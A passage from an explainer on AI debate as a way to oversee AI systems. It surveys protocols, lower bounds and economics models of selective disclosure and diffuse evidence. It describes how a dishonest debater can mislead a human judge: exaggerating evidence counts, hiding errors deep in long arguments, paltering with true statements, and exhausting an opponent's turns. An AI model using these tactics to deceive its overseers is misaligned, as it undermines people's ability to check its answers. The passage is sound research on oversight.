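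Bob gives every sub-claim a weight, such that any set of errors big enough to overturn the conclusion weighs at least 1 in total. He chooses the weights with the smallest possible sum, which equals ρ. He then draws sub-claims at random, with probability proportional to their weights. If Alice's conclusion is false, her false sub-claims weigh at least 1 in total, so each draw hits one of them with probability at least 1/ρ.

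This ρ is the same number as in the definition of stability, so the two protocols cover the same questions. The rules set a limit on ρ in advance, and Alice loses if she exceeds it.

At each level, then, a false claim leads to a false sub-claim with probability at least 1/ρ. Over d levels, the chance of catching Alice is at least

1/ρ^d

so the debate has to run on the order of ρ^d times to catch her reliably. Take three levels with 99 sub-claims in every split. If ρ is 4, each run catches a lie with probability at least 1/64, and 191 runs catch it with 95% probability. Each run ends with one human judgement, whereas the full tree has 970,299 claims at the bottom. If ρ is 50, the guarantee for a single run falls to one in 125,000, and the same confidence takes about 370,000 runs.

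An honest Alice with a stable argument wins every run. Bob's method works no matter how Alice cheats, and it works on each question separately, whereas the 2025 guarantee was an average over many questions and needed a Bob fitted to Alice's strategy. Honesty is therefore a dominant strategy for both debaters. Training should also be easier, since neither debater has to keep adjusting to changes in the other's strategy.

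The condition about stable arguments matters a great deal, because when the evidence is very close and no other argument is available, an honest report is certain to lose. Suppose exactly 50 of the 99 papers support the claim and the limit on ρ is 4. If Alice reports the true count, she loses at once. If she says 66, her argument passes the sensitivity test, and a single check finds one of her 16 lies only 24% of the time. A dozen checks would catch her 96% of the time, so exaggerating gains her little if the debate runs often enough.

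### Why no other protocol does better

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* proves that cleverer rules can't preserve the advantage in the close cases if human judgement is a black box, meaning that one can ask for a person's verdict on a question but can't see how the person reaches it.

The proof's assumptions favor the honest side. It treats an honest Bob and the judge as a single checker that sees Alice's entire tree of claims and can ask for m human verdicts in any order. Suppose that Alice's conclusion is true. If every split has a sensitivity of at least ρ, then some set of claims at the bottom of the tree would overturn the conclusion if they were false, and the checker has a probability of at most m/ρ^d of examining at least one of them. Now suppose there is a second world in which exactly those claims are false and Alice argues just as before. Unless the checker examines one of them,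 the two worlds look identical to it, so it gives the same verdict in both and is wrong in one.

To be right 90% of the time in either world, the checker needs at least 0.8 × ρ^d verdicts. With three levels, that is about 51 when ρ is 4 and 100,000 when ρ is 50. The 2026 protocol therefore uses the fewest verdicts possible, to within modest factors. This is true of every argument, not just the hardest ones. The proof assumes that the questions at the bottom of the tree are all different, since otherwise one verdict could settle many of them.

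This is compatible with the 2023 result, in which a fixed number of human judgements is enough for an argument of any length, because the lower bound counts Bob's checks as well as the judge's. In the 2023 protocol, Bob checks the whole argument himself by predicting what a human would say about each step, and a person judges only the disputed step. For a tree with 99 branches at each of ten levels, Bob would have to check 99^10 claims, about 10^20, which is more than any debater could get through.

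Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, showed that some robust questions don't need Bob, whose main job may be only to draw sub-claims at random. If a conclusion stays the same when up to a fraction ε of the answers beneath it are wrong, then a false conclusion needs more than that fraction of false answers, and a judge can catch a single AI by spot-checking about 1/ε answers. Guan, Kalai and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding*, built a faster version in which the judge resets the AI to an earlier state between questions, so that it can't adapt its answers. In a test with a digit classifier like the judge in the 2018 pixel experiment, the checker typically consulted the classifier 76 times for calculations that would otherwise have consulted it up to 67 million times.

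These single-AI protocols need the whole calculation to be specified in advance, whereas in the 2026 debate Alice can choose how to split each claim as she goes. Still, they suggest that on robust questions the true side's advantage comes mostly from the structure of the argument rather than the debater's skill.

An opponent makes much more difference on fragile questions. Chen and colleagues cite a proof by Barbara, Chiesa and Guan that no single-AI protocol can efficiently check every calculation that relies on black-box answers. If the conclusion depends on all of the answers, the judge has to check them all. Debate avoids this by assuming that one debater is honest and has already checked them. In *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?*, Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız (2026) propose another solution, in which whoever gives an answer also signs it cryptographically so that the AI can't forge it.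 The judge then doesn't have to ask again, but a person would still have to give and sign every answer once.

The lower bound would also fail if the debaters knew something about how the black box produces its answers. Chen and colleagues need only one query when the answers follow a low-degree polynomial, a simple kind of algebraic formula. Nobody knows of a formula like that for human judgement. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* leaves open whether some weaker assumption about how people judge would be enough to avoid the bound.

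### Robust and fragile arguments

The true side is therefore safe when its argument still holds despite a few errors. If 80 of 99 sound studies favour a drug, a dishonest debater must misreport dozens of them to deny that it works, and a few random checks will probably expose this. Much of empirical science and law relies on accumulating evidence in this way, as do conclusions drawn from many weak signs, none of which is essential.

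A proof is the opposite case, since a single bad step ruins it. If it is short enough to write out in full, Bob can read all of it and the 2023 protocol protects the true side. If it is too long, no one involved can tell a correct proof from one with a well-hidden error, and the true side has no advantage. For mathematical sub-claims, *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* suggests requiring proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step, and keeping debate for the less exact parts of an argument.

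Many fragile arguments are not formal proofs. In physics debates run by Barnes and Christiano, one honest argument had about 30 claims when less than half of it was written out. To side with the honest debater, the judge often had to be at least 99% confident about a claim at the bottom of the argument, which Barnes and Christiano thought was probably too much to ask. If a judge is right about each step 99% of the time, and the errors are independent, the judge will accept all the steps in a true 60-step argument only 55% of the time.

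Chen and colleagues recommend redundancy, such as asking several people about each step and taking the majority view. This would help with careless judges but much less with a liar. If three people answer each question in a chain of a thousand steps, the liar has to misreport two answers instead of one, but can still hide them at any of the thousand steps. An honest debater would do better to look for separate evidence for the same conclusion that doesn't depend on those steps.

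Such evidence won't always exist. Barnes and Christiano believed that many important decisions rest on arguments that are neither small enough nor robust enough to check in this way. Experts rely on long chains of reasoning when they are confident they would have noticed a mistake. A mathematician trusts the proof behind a primality test for this reason, but wouldn't trust a list of ranges that supposedly contain no factors. If the judge could share that confidence, a long honest argument might win. But an expert's confidence often comes from having worked through many similar problems, and the debater would have to justify it to a judge who hasn't.

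## Does the true conclusion still win when both sides say only true things?

If a debater says only true things, the opponent has no lie to expose. Suppose a charity is considering a second-hand van, and a mechanic has tested its brakes, engine, steering, gearbox and bodywork. The van is worth buying if at least three of the five passed, but only the brakes and engine did. The seller shows the charity the mechanic's notes on those two parts and doesn't mention the rest.

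If each part had an even chance of passing, the van had a 50% chance of being worth buying before the seller spoke. To a buyer who takes the two notes at face value, the van now needs at least one pass among the other three parts, which has a probability of 7/8, or 87.5%. The seller has made a false conclusion look likely by selective disclosure, which means arguing only with true statements but choosing which ones to show.

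A more careful buyer would ask how the seller chose the notes. Suppose the seller had time to show exactly two and would have shown two passes whenever there were two to show. There are at least two passes in 26 of the 32 possible sets of results, and the van is worth buying in 16 of those 26. That is a 62% chance, so the careful buyer still buys it. The economics paper *Selected Facts* describes the general method. The speaker makes the same argument in cases where a fully informed listener would agree and in cases where one wouldn't, so the actual listener can't tell them apart.

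But if the seller had time to show all five notes and showed only the same two, that should put the buyer off, because a seller with a third pass would have shown it.

### Unravelling

Economists worked out this kind of reasoning around 1980 and call it unravelling. Suppose the charity pays £1,000 for each part it expects to have passed, and sellers must either hand over the mechanic's full report or keep quiet. If every seller kept quiet, the charity would expect 2.5 passes and offer £2,500. Sellers with three or more passes would do better by handing over the report, so the charity would then expect fewer passes from those who kept quiet.

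| Sellers still keeping quiet | Charity's offer to them | Who now hands over the report |
|---|---|---|
| All | £2,500 | Those with three, four or five passes |
| Those with two passes or fewer | £1,563 | Those with two |
| Those with one pass or none | £833 | Those with one |
| Those with no passes | £0 | Nobody gains by it |

In the end the charity knows how many parts passed on every van, and it didn't need an opponent to find out.

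Milgrom and Roberts (1986), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, found that a decision-maker may need only one advocate, rather than competing ones, if the decision-maker thinks strategically, knows which facts matter and knows what the advocate wants. The charity meets these conditions. It also knows that the seller has the report, can't forge it and can show it for free.

A buyer who has never heard of the gearbox test won't notice that it is missing. *What the Seller Won't Tell You* (Milgrom, 2008) describes a furnace salesman whose chart shows one model with the lower lifetime cost, counting purchase and fuel. A customer who doesn't know what other furnaces are on the market can't tell which ones the salesman left off the chart.

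### What an opponent adds

An opponent can supply facts that the judge didn't know to ask for. Suppose a rival dealer has also seen the mechanic's report and wants the charity to turn the van down. This time the charity is naive, meaning that it goes by the notes it is shown and draws no conclusions from the missing ones. It will still decide correctly.

1. Suppose the charity is about to make the wrong decision on the facts it has seen.
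2. The two dealers want opposite decisions, so one of them wants the right one.
3. That dealer can show all the remaining notes, and the charity decides correctly once it has all five.
4. That dealer therefore has a reason to go on, and the debate won't stop at the wrong decision.

After the seller's two notes, the naive charity thinks the van has an 87.5% chance of being worth buying. Its estimate falls to 75% when the rival shows that the steering failed, then to 50% with the evidence about the gearbox and to zero with the evidence about the bodywork. The side arguing for the true conclusion has an advantage because a complete record favors it, so the other side can win only if the debate ends early.

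Milgrom and Roberts concluded that if the parties' interests are opposed enough, competition can reduce or even remove the judge's need for background knowledge and strategic thinking. Competition alone doesn't generally do this. For example, two furnace salesmen may attack each other's models while neither mentions that insulating the house would save more money. Milgrom and Roberts found that in some settings the judge needs both competing advocates and scepticism about what they leave out.

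When two debaters defend different answers and only one can win, their interests are always opposed. But if both answers are wrong, neither debater has a reason to bring up the facts that support a third answer.

The four-step argument also works only if the rival has the whole report, can show it for free and has time to show all of it. Later models relax these assumptions.

### When the judge doesn't know who has evidence

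Unravelling stops early if some sellers have nothing to show. Suppose half of all vans are worth buying and 80% of sellers have had theirs tested. Sellers with good results show them, and sellers with bad results pretend they never had a test. Out of 100 vans, 40 have hidden bad results and 20 are untested, 10 of which are good. So a van whose seller shows nothing has a 10 in 60, or one in six, chance of being worth buying. Sellers of bad vans get more than their vans are worth, and honest sellers of good but untested vans get less.

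Witnesses can also withhold what they know by claiming ignorance. *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty* discusses the testimony of Alberto Gonzales, a former US attorney general, as a case in which listeners had to judge both the facts and how much he knew about them.

*The Burden of Proof in a Game of Persuasion* (Shin, 1994) studies this problem in a dispute over compensation, where an arbitrator decides how much a defendant should pay a plaintiff. Each party may have evidence that the right sum lies above or below certain amounts. They submit evidence simultaneously and can withhold it but can't forge it. The unravelling argument fails because the arbitrator can't verify what each party knows. Shin found an equilibrium in which each party submits only evidence that helps its own case, and the arbitrator interprets missing evidence according to how well informed each party is likely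 to be.

In a simplified case, suppose a plaintiff's claim is as likely to be true as false. If it is true, the plaintiff has proof 90% of the time. If it is false, the defendant has proof 40% of the time. Out of 100 disputes, 35 reach the arbitrator with no proof from either side, and the claim is true in only five of them. The arbitrator should therefore rule against a plaintiff who has no proof, and will be wrong in those five cases. Ruling against the defendant in all 35 would be wrong in 30.

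In the wedding-seating problem, likewise, the burden of proof belongs on whoever says that a plan exists.

Shin's *Adversarial and Inquisitorial Procedures in Arbitration* (1998) compares a contest, in which the parties present evidence, with an investigation by the arbitrator alone. Shin found the contest strictly better even when the arbitrator is on average as well informed as the parties, because it lets the arbitrator decide which party bears the burden of proof. In a simplified case, the parties have proof 65% of the time on average. Over 100 disputes, an arbitrator who investigates alone and finds the truth 65% of the time has to guess in 35 and gets about 17 or 18 wrong, compared with five in the contest.

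That gap exists because one party is much better informed than the other and the arbitrator knows which. If both had proof 65% of the time, silence wouldn't favour either side, and in this simplified case the contest would be no better than the investigation. Shin (1996), an earlier version of the same paper, attributes the contest's superiority to increasing returns, meaning that each improvement in a party's information is worth more than the one before. In the example, raising the defendant's chance of having proof from 40% to 80% prevents no errors, while raising the plaintiff's from 90% to 100% prevents all five.

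*Evidence Production in Adversarial vs. Inquisitorial Regimes* (Kobayashi and Froeb, 2000) compares a contest between opposing parties with a neutral investigation and finds that neither is better in every case. In its model, evidence costs money to produce. Each party shows the piece that favours it most, while a neutral investigator takes the average of what it finds. The parties are better informed, but the investigator is unbiased. A party that can afford to search longer will find more favourable evidence to show, whether or not it is right. If each trial of a useless drug has a 5% chance of looking favourable, a company that runs 20 trials has a 64% chance of getting at least one favourable result to show.

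### When showing or hiding evidence has a price

Kartik, Lee and Suen (2019), in *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating and Applications to Communication Games*, found that whether an opponent makes a debater more forthcoming depends on what the debater loses by showing or hiding evidence. In their model, each advocate may or may not have evidence, their pieces of evidence are independent given the truth, and an advocate without evidence can't prove that it has none. If advocates lose nothing by either showing or hiding evidence, each hides exactly what it would have hidden if it were the only advocate. The judge then learns more from having a second advocate only because the second may have evidence too.

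If presenting evidence takes money or effort, adding a second advocate can lead the first to present less of it. Suppose an advocate privately thinks her claim has a 60% chance of being true, and expects the judge to put it at 40% if she says nothing. If she is the only advocate, commissioning an expert report would raise the judge's estimate by 20 points. But if an opponent is certain to reveal the truth, she expects a 60% chance that the judge ends up at 100% and a 40% chance that the judge ends up at zero. The average is 60% whether or not she pays for the report, so she doesn't commission it.

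An opponent who might or might not reveal the truth has a weaker effect in the same direction. Each advocate can rely on the other in this way, so both may show less than they would alone. Kartik and colleagues found that adding an advocate can leave the judge worse off, even one who wants the opposite verdict from the first.

In Kartik and colleagues' model, when hiding evidence costs money, competition makes both sides show more of it, and an additional advocate always helps the judge. One example they mention is the $70 million fine that a US regulator imposed on Honda in 2015 for failing to report hundreds of death and injury claims. When presenting evidence costs money instead, an additional advocate may not help the judge.

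### Five facts and room for two

A debate may also be too short to bring out every fact. *Debates and Decisions* (Glazer and Rubinstein, 2001) analyses a case just like the van. Five independent facts each favour one of two answers, and the right answer is the one most of them favour. Both debaters know all five facts and the judge knows none. Debaters can only show facts that favour their own side, and the judge hears just two facts in total.

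The judge chooses a rule for deciding who wins before the debate, and the debaters know the rule. Glazer and Rubinstein counted how many of the 32 possible sets of facts lead to the wrong answer under each rule. A judge who ignored the debaters and always gave the same answer would be wrong in 16 of the 32 cases.

| Rule, applied to the van | Wrong decisions out of 32 |
|---|---|
| The seller wins by showing any two passes | 10 |
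| The seller wins by showing two passes from the same group (brakes, engine and steering, or gearbox and bodywork) | 4 |
| Seller and rival each show one fact simultaneously, under the best rule | 5 |
| The seller shows one pass and the rival answers with one failure, under the best rule | 3 |

When only one speaker presents facts, giving the judge a better rule for interpreting them prevents six errors. Adding an opponent who can reply prevents only one error compared with the best single-speaker rule. So in this model, much of the true side's advantage comes from how the judge interprets the facts, and only a little comes from the opponent.

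The rule that gives only three wrong decisions looks arbitrary.

| The seller shows that this part passed | The rival wins by showing that this part failed |
|---|---|
| Brakes | Engine |
| Engine | Steering or bodywork |
| Steering | Gearbox |
| Gearbox | Engine or bodywork |
| Bodywork | Brakes or gearbox |

If the seller shows that the brakes passed, the rival must answer by showing that the engine failed. A failed gearbox is not enough, even though the gearbox matters just as much to the van's value. By showing the gearbox instead, the rival reveals that the engine passed, so the judge learns about both parts from one reply.

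Even this rule fails for the van in the example. The seller shows that the brakes passed. The engine passed too, so the rival loses despite having three failures to report. This happens even though the true side knows every fact, the false side has told no lies, and no other rule would serve the judge better under these limits.

Glazer and Rubinstein suspected that people already use rules of this kind. They asked 38 students to imagine arguing that education had improved in most of the world's capitals, against an opponent who had just shown that it had declined in Bangkok. The students could answer with Manila, Mexico City, Cairo or Brussels. Half chose Manila, and no other city got more than 21%. When Amsterdam replaced Bangkok, 78% of another 62 students chose Brussels. The pattern was similar for days of the week. Of 58 students who had to answer an expert's report on Tuesday's television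 programmes, about 69% preferred Wednesday's report to Thursday's.

These habits don't necessarily lead the judge to the right conclusion. If the judge requires only that debaters answer a Far Eastern city with another Far Eastern city, and any other city with one from outside the Far East, the judge gets seven cases out of 32 wrong. The judge would make fewer mistakes by hearing a single speaker under the best rule.

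### Making a selective speaker commit

Glazer and Rubinstein also describe a rule that never gives the wrong answer. The seller names three parts that passed, without proof, and the rival wins by showing that one of them failed. An honest seller with three passes can't lose. A seller with only two has to name at least one part that failed, and the rival can expose the lie with a single note.

This rule works better than the earlier ones because it lets the seller make a false claim that the rival can refute. The rival could not refute the notes on the brakes and engine, but can refute the claim that three parts passed. A judge can therefore turn selective disclosure back into the kind of dispute that debate handles well by asking for a claim that would settle the question if true.

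An error-free rule also exists for debaters who say only true things, if the seller may begin by admitting a fault. The rival can then win only by showing that one of three particular other parts also failed. Under the rules in the tables, debaters could never say anything against their own side.

Lipman and Seppi (1995), in *Robust Inference in Communication Games with Partial Provability*, studied how much speakers need to be able to prove. In their model, several informed speakers with their own interests speak in turn to a judge who knows almost nothing about their preferences or strategies. Speakers can make claims they can't prove. If the judge knows only that the speakers want different decisions, surprisingly little proof is enough for the judge to reach the full truth. The judge can believe a claim until someone refutes it, because whenever the judge is wrong, some speaker has a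 reason to correct the mistake.

An earlier working paper by the same economists, *Partial Provability in Communication Games*, lists advertising, fights for control of companies, political debates, lobbying and trials as examples. In all of these, the speakers' rewards depend on the decision and not directly on the facts. The true side's advantage in this model comes from both the conflict of interest and the ability to disprove a false claim. If the rival can see that the gearbox failed but has no note to prove it, the seller can safely name the gearbox as one of the three.

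### How true statements mislead people

Outside these models, people often mislead each other with true statements. A seller who is asked whether a van ever breaks down might reply that it started first time this morning. *Artful Paltering* (Rogers, Zeckhauser and colleagues, 2017) calls this paltering, "the active use of truthful statements to convey a misleading impression". It differs from lying by omission, in which someone just fails to mention a relevant fact.

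Rogers and colleagues ran two pilot studies and six experiments on paltering, which means using true statements to mislead, and found it common in negotiations. Time magazine reported that the experiments had more than 1,750 participants, and that over half the business executives in one study admitted to paltering. According to the researchers' 2014 working paper, paltering can help negotiators get a larger share of what is at stake, but it also carries risks for them.

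These results warrant some caution because a Harvard investigation later concluded that Francesca Gino, one of the paper's five authors, had committed research misconduct in other work. Gino denies committing misconduct. The paper appears on Many Co-Authors, a site where Gino's collaborators report who handled the data in each of their joint studies.

In *Quantifying the impact of misinformation and vaccine-skeptical content on Facebook*, Allen, Watts and Rand (2024) ran experiments with 18,725 participants to measure how vaccine stories affected people's intention to get a COVID-19 vaccine. They combined the results with crowdsourced ratings and a machine-learning model to estimate the effect of 13,206 vaccine-related links on Facebook. A story's total effect depended on how much it changed each viewer's mind and how many people saw it.

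Fact-checkers had flagged some of the stories as false. Others were unflagged but still encouraged doubt about vaccines. Penn Engineering contrasts a false post about tracking microchips in the vaccine with a factual article about a healthy young person who died after vaccination. Allen and colleagues estimated that the unflagged sceptical stories reduced vaccination intentions 46 times as much as the flagged ones. In an exploratory analysis, they estimated that as many as three million more Americans might have had the vaccine if Facebook users hadn't seen the unflagged stories.

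Much of that difference came from reach. According to MIT Sloan (2024), an unflagged story was less persuasive per view than a flagged one, but far more people saw the unflagged stories. If a flagged story was twice as persuasive per view, the unflagged stories would have needed 92 times as many views to do 46 times the damage. ScienceAlert reported that the unflagged stories came largely from credible mainstream outlets and had hundreds of millions of views. The study shows that a true story can mislead people and that fact-checkers who look only for falsehoods will miss it, but it doesn't show that a selective truth persuades a listener better than a lie.

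The best predictor of the harm a story did was how strongly it implied that vaccines are a health risk, according to a summary by VaccineNation. A report of one death can imply a serious risk even if every statement in it is true. To judge the risk, readers would also need to know how many people had the vaccine and how many of them would have died in the same period without it.

An opponent could supply those two numbers. A reader who weighs evidence correctly would then hardly change their mind because of one death, however vivid the story. But real readers may remember the story and forget the numbers, or the opponent may answer with an equally selective story about an unvaccinated person who died.

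Allen and colleagues estimated the effect of the stories without an opponent's reply, and a negotiator who hears a misleading answer usually has no informed rival there to correct it. Neither study measured how much of the false impression would survive a reply. Researchers could test this by showing one group a misleading but true story on its own, a second group the same story followed by the missing numbers, and a third group the story followed by a selective reply from the opposing side.

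## What happens when the evidence for the right answer is diffuse or hard to put into words?

One short claim, that three of the charity van's five parts had passed, was enough to settle the question. Many right answers rest on evidence that nobody can present so briefly. Diffuse evidence consists of many weak signs, none convincing alone, so the debate may end before the true side has presented enough of them, and more time helps. Tacit knowledge lets a person judge correctly without being able to state the reasons, so the true side may have nothing to present, and more time does little to help.

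### A hundred weak signs

Suppose Alice argues in a debate that Rembrandt painted a certain picture, and Bob argues that it is a copy. The picture has 100 small features that bear on the question, such as the weave of the canvas, a pigment or the shape of an ear, and each independently points to the truth with probability 0.6. Alice is right, and 60 of the features favour her, while the other 40 favour Bob.

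Each sign multiplies the odds by 0.6/0.4, or 1.5, in favour of the answer it supports. Bob's 40 signs cancel 40 of Alice's and leave her 20 ahead. Someone who began undecided and saw all 100 would therefore put the odds that the picture is genuine at

1.5^20 ≈ 3,300 to 1

If each debater may show the judge only five signs, Alice and Bob each show five of their own, and the judge is back at even odds.

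Scepticism about missing evidence doesn't help here. The van's buyer could learn something from the notes a seller failed to show, but each of these debaters can almost always find five signs for their side, whichever answer is right. The judge would do better to ignore the debaters and pick ten signs at random. Siding with the majority of those ten, and tossing a coin if they split evenly, gives the right answer about 74% of the time, compared with 50% for the debate, which also shows the judge ten signs.

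### Feature debates

Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, built a general model of contests like this, which they call feature debates. A feature is an elementary fact about the world, like a pixel in the handwritten-digit experiment. Both debaters know every feature, and each answers the question with a number between 0 and 1, such as the probability that the picture is genuine. They then take turns revealing features, N each. They reveal only true values, because the opponent could point out a lie and the judge could check it. The judge updates correctly on each feature but doesn't account for how the debaters chose it. The debater whose answer is closer to the judge's final estimate wins.

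In a debate of N rounds, the true answer wins if it depends on at most N features, because either debater can reveal all of them alone. One more feature can be enough to prevent this. For example, a ten-round debate might be about whether a lamp is on, when the lamp has eleven switches and flipping any of them changes its state. A judge who knows the positions of only ten switches can't tell whether the lamp is on. Either debater can spend all ten turns on irrelevant things, and the other then can't reveal all eleven positions. Both debaters therefore do best by answering 50%, although both can see the lamp. Kovařík and Carey proved that with N + 1 relevant features the error can be one half on average, and as large as possible in the worst case.

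A debater can also use up the opponent's turns. Bob might show that the picture contains a pigment first made after Rembrandt's death. Alice's case then fails unless she uses a turn to show that a restorer added it. In harsher versions of the model, she needs several turns to explain away one such objection.

The arithmetic is simpler for independent evidence, like the signs in the picture. If one measures a sign's strength by the logarithm of the factor by which it multiplies the odds, strengths add up, and each debater does best by showing the strongest signs available. When the debate ends, the judge's log-odds are wrong by

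(strength of Alice's unshown signs) − (strength of Bob's unshown signs)

Each sign in the picture has a strength of ln 1.5, or about 0.405. After five rounds Alice has 55 signs left and Bob has 35, and the difference of 20 signs adds up to 8.1, which corresponds to odds of about 3,300 to 1. The judge ends up at 50% and so has missed everything the debate should have conveyed. If the debaters could choose their answers, both would say 50% to match the judge, even though both know that the right figure is 99.97%.

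Allowing more rounds makes no difference until Bob runs out of signs.

| Signs each side may show | What the judge sees | Odds that the picture is genuine |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 against 5 | 1 to 1 |
| 40 | 40 against 40 | 1 to 1 |
| 45 | 45 against 40 | 7.6 to 1 |
| 50 | 50 against 40 | 58 to 1 |
| 60 | 60 against 40 | 3,300 to 1 |

Kovařík and Carey do have guarantees for shorter debates, but these depend on the evidence getting weaker as the debate goes on. Suppose a question rests on K independent signs and each debater has shown N, strongest first. None of the remaining K − 2N signs can be stronger than the last one its side showed, which limits how much they could change the verdict. If there are twelve signs and each debater has shown five, two remain. If each side's last sign changed the odds by a factor of 1.1, the judge's odds are off by a factor of at most 1.1², or 1.21. For the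 picture, the same formula gives a limit of 1.5^90, about seven quadrillion, which is too large to be useful.

Another of their bounds covers questions with infinitely many features, each able to shift the answer only half as much as the one before. Each argument reveals one binary digit of one feature. In a long debate of N rounds, the error is at most about L/2^√N, where L is the most by which the answer can vary. After a hundred rounds, that is less than a thousandth of L. The signs in the picture all matter equally, so this bound doesn't apply to them either.

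The judge also wouldn't notice that anything was wrong. Kovařík and Carey suggest swapping the speaking order as a check, since a debate whose outcome depends heavily on who speaks first is probably far from tracking the truth. The debate about the picture passes this check because the judge ends at even odds whoever speaks first, even though that is badly wrong both times.

### Claiming a total

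Debaters in this model can reveal features but can't summarise them. Kovařík and Carey think that debate's success probably depends critically on high-level claims, which commit a debater and can be falsified by later argument.

In the debate about the picture, the judge could ask each side to list at least 51 signs that support its answer. Alice can do this honestly, but Bob has only 40 such signs, so at least 11 entries on his list are false. If Alice knows all the signs, she can point to one of the false entries, and the judge only needs to check that one.

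If she doesn't know which entries are false, she can draw from Bob's list at random, much as in the protocol that checks one sub-claim at random. One draw has a 22% chance of being a false entry. Ten draws, the number of signs the judge was already willing to look at, have a 93% chance of including at least one. With a closer split of 55 to 45, Bob needs only six false entries, and the chance that ten draws include one is 75%.

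A judge with time for ten signs can usually settle a question that rests on a hundred, provided that counting is the right method. Bob may accept Alice's total and argue that it means little. Suppose the signs come in groups of ten, and all ten in a group have one cause, such as a batch of canvas that several workshops shared. Then 60 signs against 40 amount to six against four, and the odds are 1.5², or 2.25 to 1. In practice, a dispute about diffuse evidence may well depend on whether the signs share causes, which the count can't resolve. The debaters would have to argue about that instead, but it is at least a single question that they can put to the judge.

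### Demanding an arbitrary kind of example

A judge can also find out which side has more evidence without asking for a total. In *Designing Rules for Choosing a Winner in a Debate*, Heckett and Conitzer (2025) imagine a politician who wants to know whether rises in the minimum wage have more often gone with higher or lower productivity. Two economists with opposite views must each supply four historical examples. One has 32 to choose from and the other has eight, so both can easily find four. But the politician could announce that examples from countries with seven letters in their names will count for more. The economist with 32 examples is more likely to have some that fit, even though the spelling has nothing to do with wages.

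Someone who lies about having lived in a city faces the same difficulty. Five well-prepared details are enough for a short conversation, but not if the listener asks about something the liar didn't prepare, such as which bus goes to the hospital.

Heckett and Conitzer turn the idea into a precise rule. There are 35,960 ways to choose four examples out of 32, but only 70 ways to choose them out of eight. Before the debate, the politician marks about 0.45% of all sets of four at random, separately for each economist. A marked set beats an unmarked one, and a coin toss for each pair of marked sets decides in advance which one wins. On average, the economist with 32 examples can offer 162 marked sets, and the economist with eight can offer 0.3. If the economist with eight has a marked set, about half of the other economist's 162 will beat it. Heckett and Conitzer calculate that the politician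 can identify the economist with more examples at least 99.99% of the time.

To choose the winning set, each economist has to know what the other could offer. If they don't know this, the politician can instead publish a random ranking of all the sets and let the higher-ranked set win. Each economist then offers their highest-ranked set, and each side's chance of winning is proportional to the number of sets it has.

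This ranking rule works surprisingly well on the picture, because a modest lead in signs becomes a large lead in sets of signs.

| Signs in a set | Sets Alice can show | Sets Bob can show | How often Alice wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 40 | 60% |
| 2 | 1,770 | 780 | 69% |
| 5 | 5.5 million | 0.66 million | 89% |
| 10 | 75 billion | 0.85 billion | 99% |

With five signs from each side, the judge again sees ten signs and is now right 89% of the time, compared with 74% for a blind draw and 50% for the ordinary debate. The improvement comes from the debaters' search through five million sets of signs. That search needs a computer, so the rule suits AI debaters better than economists.

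Judging by a fixed rule has limits even in theory. When debaters don't know each other's options, in some cases no rule can make the error fall faster than the ratio of the weaker side's options to the stronger side's. Checking whether a perfect rule exists is in general as hard as the wedding-seating problem. The judge also has to announce the rule in advance and stick to it, even if the losing side's examples look better.

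A more practical weakness is that the rule rewards the number of signs and ignores their strength. Suppose each of Bob's 40 signs doubled the odds, while each of Alice's 60 multiplied them by 1.5. The full evidence would favour Bob by 30 to 1, but the ranking rule with sets of five would still choose Alice 89% of the time. An ordinary debate would get this case right, because Bob's best five signs outweigh hers by about 4 to 1. Before choosing between the two formats, a judge therefore needs some idea of whether the sides differ in the number of their signs or in the strength of each one. A debater who can easily manufacture weak examples would also prefer the ranking rule, because it counts them.

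### Knowing more than one can tell

These remedies all require someone to list the signs. Suppose instead that Alice is a curator who has looked at Rembrandts for thirty years. She can tell that the picture is genuine but can't explain how.

The philosopher Michael Polanyi called this kind of knowledge "tacit". In *The Tacit Dimension* (1966), he started from the fact that "we can know more than we can tell". His example was that people can pick out a face they know from a thousand others, but usually can't say how. He added that they can communicate some of this knowledge if someone gives them the means, as the police had begun to do by showing witnesses collections of noses, mouths and other features to choose from.

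Asking people for reasons may even make their judgement worse. In *Thinking too much*, Wilson and Schooler (1991) had 49 students taste five strawberry jams and compared their preferences with those of trained experts. Half the students wrote down why they liked or disliked each jam before rating them, while the others gave reasons for their choice of university major. According to The MIT Press Reader's *What the Science Actually Says About Unconscious Decision Making*, the correlation with the experts' ranking was 0.55 for students who hadn't explained their preferences and 0.11 for those who had.

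In another experiment, 243 students chose college courses. Some analysed their reasons, and others had to evaluate every attribute of every course. Both groups agreed less with expert opinion than students who did neither. Wilson and Schooler think that analysing reasons draws attention to the wrong criteria, while rating every attribute makes the options seem more alike. The second effect is especially worrying for debate, because two thorough debaters would take a judge through every attribute.

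If these results hold, a debate about jam would go badly for the true side. Alice, arguing for the better jam, would talk about chunkiness or tartness because those are easy to name, but Bob could find equally nameable virtues in a worse jam, and they would hardly discuss what makes the better jam better.

The jam study is small, though, and The MIT Press Reader gives reasons for caution. Most of the students tasted all five jams before explaining any of their reactions, so they may have forgotten or confused some of the tastes. In an early version, five students explained their reaction to each jam right after tasting it, and they agreed more closely with the experts, though five is too few to conclude much. Expert tasters also have a vocabulary for what they taste, so they may be able to put into words some of what students can't.

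The experts may also be the wrong standard for someone else's taste. Wilson, Lisle and colleagues (1993) accepted that a preference changed by reflection could be better informed, but argued that it can still leave people worse off. In their experiment, students who had analysed their reasons before choosing a poster to take home were less satisfied with it some weeks later than students who had not.

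None of this shows that people decide better by not thinking. In an experiment published in *Science*, 60% of participants who solved anagrams instead of thinking about a choice between four cars chose the best car, compared with 25% of those who deliberated. But many researchers couldn't reproduce this result, and in a later experiment with almost 400 people, about 60% chose the best option whether they deliberated or not.

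### Describing a face

Researchers have tested the effect of putting knowledge into words much more thoroughly with faces. In the original experiment by Schooler and Engstler-Schooler (1990), people watched a 30-second video of a bank robbery. Some then described the robber while others did something unrelated, and all tried to find him in a line-up of eight photographs. Those who had described him did 25 percentage points worse. Schooler called this verbal overshadowing.

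Other laboratories had trouble reproducing the result, and in 2014 a large group of them repeated the experiment with a common protocol. The first round mistakenly used different timings from the original, so they ran a second. *Turning the Lens* (Schooler, 2014) reports both rounds.

| Study | When people described the robber | Drop in correct identifications |
|---|---|---|
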